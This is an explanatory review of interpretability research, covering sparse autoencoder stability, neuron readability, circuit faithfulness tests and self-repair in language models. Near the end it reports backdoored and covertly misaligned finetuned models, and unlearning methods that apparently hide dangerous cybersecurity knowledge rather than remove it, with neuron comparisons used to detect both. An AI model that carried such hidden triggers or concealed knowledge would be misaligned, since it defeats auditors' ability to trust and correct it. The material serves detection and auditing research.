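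Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict fairly accurately where the feature would be active. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the training objective, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small change improves. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and the older sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, although TopK had done better in the artificial test. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

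*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) gives a partial reply. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. To test which features mattered, they then deleted some from the reconstructions. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. The unstable features were also more often about the surface form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their descriptions, against 11% for stable features.

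As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. We would expect this if SAEs were dividing the same region in different ways, as in the circle example. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, but did not establish how often multidimensional features cause it in real models.

Their result makes the problem look smaller, since the features that matter most for reconstruction are largely the ones that reappear. However, they obtained it mainly on a small model with a dictionary of 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. A feature could also reappear without being one of the model's own units, because any sufficiently common pattern in the text could turn up in every run, whether or not the model uses it.

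### Readable features from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. The resulting models have learned nothing and produce nonsense. They trained SAEs on these models' activations and had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. The language model then had to judge, using only the description, whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

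In many settings, features from the random transformers scored about as well as features from the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token. Features from this control scored close to chance.

People often infer from a readable feature that the model has learned the corresponding concept. The experiment shows that this inference is unsafe, because the readability may come from the text. Suppose that each input vector x is a sparse combination of properties of the text. If z lists the strengths of those properties and the matrix D holds their directions, then x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

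Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an SAE could recover it and find readable features that did not come from training. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with a nonlinear step make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect matters more.

Some of Heap and colleagues' own measurements suggest that SAEs do learn something from trained models, and they do not claim otherwise. In trained transformers, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, whereas features from random transformers mostly responded to one token or a few at every layer. The readability scores also distinguished trained from random models more clearly when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference with their one-layer transformer. Adam Karvonen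 and colleagues extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones.

Some individual features are also hard to explain as mere reflections of the input. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on a function that added numbers indirectly, by calling another function, but not on one that called a multiplication function instead. A random network is unlikely to produce that pattern. The random-network experiment therefore casts more doubt on average readability scores than on features supported by this kind of evidence.

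Korznikov and colleagues asked a similar question about the SAE itself, using some of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues released in December 2024 to compare SAEs on several measures. In one test, called sparse probing, a classifier has to recognise a topic, such as a person's profession, from one or a few features. In another, researchers test editing by moving feature strengths from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". They then check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

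The team trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs did almost as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing.

This result is less damaging than it first appears because the restriction was loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to one can still have a similarity of 0.6 to the other, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The restricted features could therefore turn a long way towards real ones. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE, and editing scores fell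 from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Sparse probing scores hardly changed, however, because with more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match a topic by chance. That test in particular is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

### Paraphrases

If features describe what a model is computing, a small change of wording that preserves the meaning should leave most of them in place. Ladner and Althoff tested this in September 2026 on SAEs and transcoders for five families of open models. They recorded the 20 most active features for a sentence, did the same for a paraphrase, and compared the two sets with the Jaccard index:

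J = (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in at least one set)

Two sets of 20 features that share 10 contain 30 different features, so J = 10/30 = 0.33. J ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

The paraphrases came in three strengths. A minor one replaced a single word with a synonym, and a medium one replaced every content word before a target word. For a major one, a language model rephrased the sentence around the target. The table gives the average index across each model's layers.

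| Model | Replacement model | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
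| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The index falls faster than the number of shared features, so the scores make the changes look larger than they are. A score of 0.78 means that roughly 17 or 18 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.54 means about 14 did. GPT-2's SAE kept about 11 after a minor paraphrase and fewer than 5 after a major one. Ladner and Althoff emphasise the worst results, which come from single layers of that SAE. But their scores are upper limits on the worst-case score, because an untested paraphrase might change more features.

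Some of the change is also legitimate, because many features respond to particular words and should change when those words do. The model's own computation may change too. Ladner and Althoff report that the underlying model predicted a different next token on 21% of the minor paraphrases, so a faithful replacement would also have had to change in those cases. The most active features are often not the most important ones, so the 20 most active can change without a change in the features that produce the answer.

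Ladner and Althoff used software that proves statements about neural networks to distinguish an unfaithful replacement from an unstable model. For each layer, they defined a region of activation space around a sentence and its variants with synonyms. The software then computed a bound δ and proved that no entry of the reconstruction differs from the true activation by more than δ anywhere in the region. For GPT-2's published replacement models, this bound was large and grew in later layers. When they deliberately searched for bad cases, they also found larger errors in later layers, so the growth was not just a result of overcautious proofs.

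They then retrained GPT-2's SAE at one layer with a penalty on this kind of error. The proven bound fell by about 90%, and the retrained SAE had about 14 features active on average, 81% fewer than before. Much of the unfaithfulness therefore came from the SAE's original training. But the features remained unstable, and the software could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the original top 20 under every change within the region. The true number may be higher, since the region includes many points that no real sentence produces. Ladner and Althoff think it reasonable to attribute the remaining instability to the model, because the retrained SAE follows it so closely. They cannot yet extend their proofs from single layers to a whole model.

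### The proxy problem

Even a replacement that matched every activation might compute those activations differently from the model. Suppose an MLP adds two single digits by a general rule. A transcoder could reproduce all of its outputs with 100 features, one for each pair of digits, and anyone who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised a table. Training might favour the table, because it needs only one active feature for each sum. An SAE, unlike a transcoder, reconstructs its own input. It could do this perfectly by copying, so an accurate reconstruction is no evidence of how earlier layers produced the activations or how later layers use them.

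Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems. Researchers can reduce it by intervening on the original model, as Templeton and colleagues did when they ablated the sadness feature. But they can only test features they have found. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. This gap was easy to notice because anyone could ask the model for a list.

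Nobody has a list of a model's dangerous abilities or hidden aims to check a dictionary against. Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful replacement can have too few features to represent something unsafe. If an auditor searches a dictionary for a feature that represents a plan to deceive and finds none, the model may still have such a plan.

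## Are individual neurons easier to read than researchers believed?

Neurons avoid part of this problem because they are the model's own units. Anyone with the weights can list all of them, and researchers can study the computation directly, without a replacement model. Researchers studied neurons long before they trained sparse autoencoders, but most moved on because so many neurons seemed to have no clear meaning. Nick Cammarata helped establish that view, but in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that it was mistaken.

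The dispute over his essay involves two questions that are easy to confuse, whether each neuron has a short description and whether many such descriptions together explain what the model does. Correctly labeling every part of a radio, for example, would not explain how the radio picks out one station.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The standard example of an unreadable neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in it that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons in the next layer that otherwise detected dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in neurons that mostly served another purpose. They could make sense of almost none of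 the neurons in the last layer.

Language models looked no better. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model from 2019. They worked in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation.
2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and guessed how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages.
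3. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "the blue sky" are 0, 9 and 1. GPT-4 might guess 0, 10 and 0 from the explanation "the colour blue", and the correlation with the real activations would be 0.99. It might guess 0, 10 and 10 from the vaguer explanation "words about clear weather", and the correlation would drop to 0.59.

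Only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, a level at which the guesses explain roughly half of the variation in the activations. That test included passages chosen because they strongly activated the neuron. On random passages, just 0.2% scored above 0.7.

A low score does not prove that a neuron is unreadable, because GPT-4 may have missed a simple description or made bad guesses from a good one. High scores were not very reliable either. Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues (2023) checked whether neurons with top-scoring explanations were active on all the text their explanations covered and on nothing else, and found high error rates. When they intervened on the neurons, they saw little or none of the effect that the explanations implied.

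### The car-and-cat neuron

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, presents his essay as a working hypothesis. He now thinks the car-and-cat neuron responds to a V shape found in both cat faces and car fronts, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and cats and cars are only examples of things that have it. This interpretation can be tested, since other V-shaped objects should activate the neuron and a cat photographed from behind should not.

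He rejects the dog circuit too. If the network had stored "car" across the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read out that combination, and he says none do. The dog circuit was also the only one of its kind the team showed, and he knows of no other published example.

Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining. He blames InceptionV1's unreadable last layer on weak tools and on architectural faults that researchers have since learned to avoid. When he trains a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data, he finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should be the most likely to respond to unrelated things. Instead, he reports, a small network has one neuron for cars in general, and a larger one has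 separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

Other work on image models supports looking beyond single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of the original network. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that had been missed when neurons were examined one at a time, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with hundreds of people, who found dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons, especially in the deepest layers. Cammarata could reply that older architectures went wrong in their deep layers, but that wouldn't explain the missing curve detectors, which were in early layers.

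Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one input, then to related inputs, and then to inputs related to those. One neuron in his essay began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would think its inputs were unrelated. But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so this kind of explanation needs evidence from the neuron's training history. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and seen the pattern everywhere he looked.

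### Neurons in large language models

Neurons in most recent language models are slightly more complicated than those in GPT-2. The activation a is a product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the token's vector, g and u are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The term with g acts as a gate and is close to zero when g · x is well below zero. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is the same vector for every input. Since u · x can be negative, the neuron can either add or subtract w. It therefore has a positive and a negative "pole", which may have different functions.

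Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and that about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 1.7% and 90% figures for readable neurons are not comparable, because they measure different things. The 2023 study tested whether an explanation could predict a neuron's activation token by token, while the new audits check whether a pole has one main job. A neuron could easily pass the audit and fail the older test. The model and the tools have also changed.

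The new figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If those weak activations count, the neuron responds to several related topics rather than one. He considers the exact percentage unimportant and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

Even a small unexplained share is large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. An unexplained share of 2% to 4% is 65,000 to 130,000 poles, which an auditor looking for one dangerous mechanism could not ignore.

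### Can descriptions predict what neurons do?

Better automation had already improved neuron descriptions before the essay appeared. In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained one small model to write several candidate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and another to predict the activations from each candidate. They then kept the description whose predictions best matched the neuron's real activations.

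Transluce used these descriptions to investigate why the model claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Many of the neurons that contributed to the mistake had descriptions about Bible verses or dates such as September 11. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off the Bible neurons, the model gave the right answer more often, which supported an explanation that few people would have guessed without the descriptions.

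In November 2026, Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs on every run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' contribution therefore comes from the minority of cases in which they are strongly active, so describing what a neuron does in those cases captures most of its contribution.

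AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways. First, a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. Second, the judge wrote new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In the third and most demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted activations that the judge had predicted from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

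The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is usually about something else. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires in them. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others. The repair test is better evidence, since it shows that the description captures much of what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

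Anthropic published independent support the same month. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

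Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output with the Jacobian lens, Anthropic's tool for translating activations into words. In their sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers may not need a new vocabulary for every layer.

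These results weaken the case against reading individual neurons, but partly because they concern what a neuron adds rather than which inputs activate it. Researchers originally defined the problem as neurons being active on unrelated inputs, and many neurons still are. The count of neurons with one meaning also depends on the lens, which can detect only concepts that a single token can express. A neuron that added "John" and something the lens cannot detect would appear to have one meaning.

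### Do the descriptions add up?

Critics of the essay were mostly concerned with the model as a whole. Potts, of Stanford University, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on formal explanations of neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely.

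Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand, so Hilton's figure is a judgement. It is still compatible with Cammarata's 90%. If 300 neurons each add 0.01 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", together they add 3.0, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as likely as "Rome". If another 290 neurons each subtract 0.01, the total is only 0.1 and the two answers are almost equally likely. Even if all 590 neurons had accurate labels, such as "French cities" or "Italian history", a researcher could not tell from the labels which answer the model will give. To predict the answer, the researcher would need to know how strongly each neuron affects the logit difference, in which direction, and why these neurons are active together.

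In 2023 Nanda and his colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to a few early MLP layers but could not explain how the neurons in those layers produce the answer. Shone and Dunlap also find that facts are spread across neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This makes the recall more readable than Nanda's team found it, although knowing that a neuron is related to a fact doesn't explain how the model retrieves it.

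For narrower tasks, researchers have assembled neurons into working circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features. Some earlier comparisons had found that a circuit needs far more neurons than features, but they counted the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden units between the MLP's two matrices.

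Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb to match its subject. They also tested questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Anthropic had studied with attribution graphs. Without using a transcoder, they found small groups of neurons that represent the intermediate step, the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. But other circuit methods had already worked on these kinds of short tasks with a single right answer.

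Neurons can do worse in larger comparisons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* tested explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on single neurons captured less of what the network does than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. People also found the neuron-based explanations harder to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this may be weak evidence about modern models.

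Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability to help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Goodfire's descriptions summarise how neurons respond to text already collected, so they would serve that purpose only if they also held for inputs unlike that text.

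The answer also matters commercially. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Neurons as safety tools

Neurons could be useful even if nobody can combine them into a full account of a model. Most tools for detecting or controlling behaviour, such as probes and SAEs, require training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test whether a model's own neurons can be used to detect or control behaviour without extra training.

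To build a detector for a kind of harmful text, researchers used either a Claude-based agent or a simple similarity search to find neurons whose descriptions, most activating passages and lens readings matched that kind of text. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when nobody has collected such examples, as with a new kind of misuse.

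To steer the model, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's output vector w to its activations. This changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The result is more favourable than the one for detection, and it makes sense because neurons already add w to the residual stream.

They also used neurons to audit models that had learned hidden behaviours during finetuning, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some test models had backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. Others had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and indicated that finetuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already had. It requires access to the original model's weights and cannot reveal a problem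 that existed before finetuning.

In the last experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity information, a process called "unlearning". The models did worse on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Testing only the models' answers would not have revealed the difference.

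## Does explaining the components explain the behaviour?

Accurate labels for every neuron would not be enough to predict how a model will answer a new question, because the answer also depends on how the neurons act together. Adding ablation results would not be enough either, because they show only how much removing a component changes the output on the prompts tested. The same problem arises with any complicated machine, even one that engineers understand completely.

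### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

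Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform small general operations, such as part of an addition, and none is specialised for a particular game, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment shows that a game won't start without a particular transistor, but not what that transistor does.

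The complete wiring map did not provide an explanation either. It let Jonas and Kording predict what the chip would do by simulating it, just as anyone with a language model's weights can find out how the model answers a prompt by running it. An explanation should let people work out the behaviour from something much simpler than the whole machine. Engineering students learn such an explanation for this chip, in which the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for instance, by adding two stored numbers), and moves on to the next. None of the methods Jonas and Kording tried led to this description.

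A video game is a hard test because it uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers do something similar when they use narrow sets of prompts, which makes their experiments easier to interpret but limits their explanations to those prompts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

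In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests for a circuit and applied them to the circuit they had identified in GPT-2 small, which names the recipient of a gift. F(M) is the full model's average score on the task, measured as the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. F(C) is the score when only the attention heads in circuit C work normally and every other head is fixed at its average output. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit without a set of components K.

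- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should score about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** the two should stay similar when they lose the same components, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small for every set K taken from the circuit.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. For each component v, there should be some set K of the circuit's other components such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

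A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on a task, with 2.7 coming from path A and 0.3 from various small components. A backup path, B, contributes nothing while A works but adds 2.5 if A fails. The table compares the model with a circuit containing only A and one containing both A and B.

| Components removed | Full model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
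|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| A | 2.8 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A and B | 0.3 | – | 0 |

The circuit with only A recovers 2.7 of the model's score of 3.0, or 90%, and it is minimal because it scores 0 without A. But the model still scores 2.8 without A, a gap of 2.8, so the circuit is badly incomplete. Adding B to the circuit reduces that gap to 0.3 but does not improve faithfulness. B looks superfluous until A is removed, which is why the minimality test removes other components first. Anyone who trusted the smaller circuit would wrongly expect the model to lose the ability if A were disabled.

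The real circuit has a similar weakness. It recovers 87% of the full model's score, but completeness is hard to check because 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps between circuit and model. When they instead searched for sets by picking heads one by one to widen the gap, the gap reached 3.09, compared with the full model's normal score of 3.56. The heads in these sets had no obvious common role.

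They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, while the main circuit's differed by 0.46, but removing parts at random quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the less complete circuit.

### How circuit scores depend on the test

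A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Some removed whole components, while others removed only the connections between them. The studies also differed in what they substituted for the removed activations, and in whether they made the substitution at every token or only where the circuit was supposed to operate.

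Miller and colleagues varied these choices on the gift-sentence circuit. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. When they removed connections only at the token positions outside the circuit's specification, the method that best matches the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Removing activations at every token gave lower scores.

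A circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's even depends on whether researchers average the scores before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1.5. Averaging the scores first gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first. They also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others can match the model's average closely and still predict its behaviour on individual prompts poorly.

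Some of these choices change what the circuit is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the position of each token. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by this test the connection does not belong in the circuit. It does belong if researchers set the activation to zero instead, because that destroys the position information. For the gift sentences, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while replacing activations with their average over similar sentences tests only how the model chooses between names.

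Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the percentage score with statistical tests of three strict requirements. First, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. Second, the network's performance without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's. Third, removing any connection in the circuit should affect performance more than removing a random connection the researchers had added to it.

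Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. None of the four circuits that researchers had found in trained models passed the first test. Two of these came from toy models: the induction circuit passed the second and third tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the third. The other two came from GPT-2 small, one for the gift sentences and one for choosing a year later than a given year, and both failed all three tests.

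The two GPT-2 circuits that Shi and colleagues tested contain much of what matters to the behaviour, along with parts that don't matter. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, but the researchers could remove about half the connections from the year circuit and about a fifth from the gift circuit without much loss of faithfulness. Passing the first two tests is also not conclusive, because a circuit passes them when the data show no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

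### New versions of the same task

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it holds for prompts unlike those used to find it. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of four standard tasks, varying the grammar, difficulty or subject matter but not the underlying task. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others, using GPT-2 small and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

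Only 43 of the 136 pairs of versions had circuits that worked on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 7 neither did. A shortfall counted as a failure if it was larger than chance would explain, so some failures may be small, but others were not. In one task, the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model has to name what is in one of them. A circuit found on questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In the task of continuing a repeated sequence, however, every circuit worked on every version tested.

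Rai, Geva and Yao also showed that one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on the box task, and the box-task circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. When they ran the same search on an equal mix of both kinds of prompt, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Of the two earlier circuits, only the addition circuit contained 15% of its connections, only the box-task circuit contained 55%, and both contained 28%.

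Addition and boxes are obviously separate tasks, but prompts within a single task could also need different circuits without researchers noticing. The usual method averages each connection's importance over all the prompts and returns one circuit, so it cannot reveal such differences. Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then finding a circuit for every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which researchers would still have to test.

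### When other components compensate

If researchers ablate a component and later components compensate for the loss, the experiment understates what the ablated component was doing. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. The backup heads for the gift sentences were the first known case, and Wang and colleagues suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

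In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. The total effect should usually be larger, because later layers also lose information they depend on.

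For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer reduced the final logit by less than the layer had directly contributed. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that had directly added 2.0 would reduce the final logit by only about 0.6.

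Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text from the training data. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so the model did better without the head.

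Part of the effect has nothing to do with backup components. Before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the stream's vector. Ablating a head often makes that vector shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. When no other component responds, the change in the logit is

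Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they consider this a rough guide.

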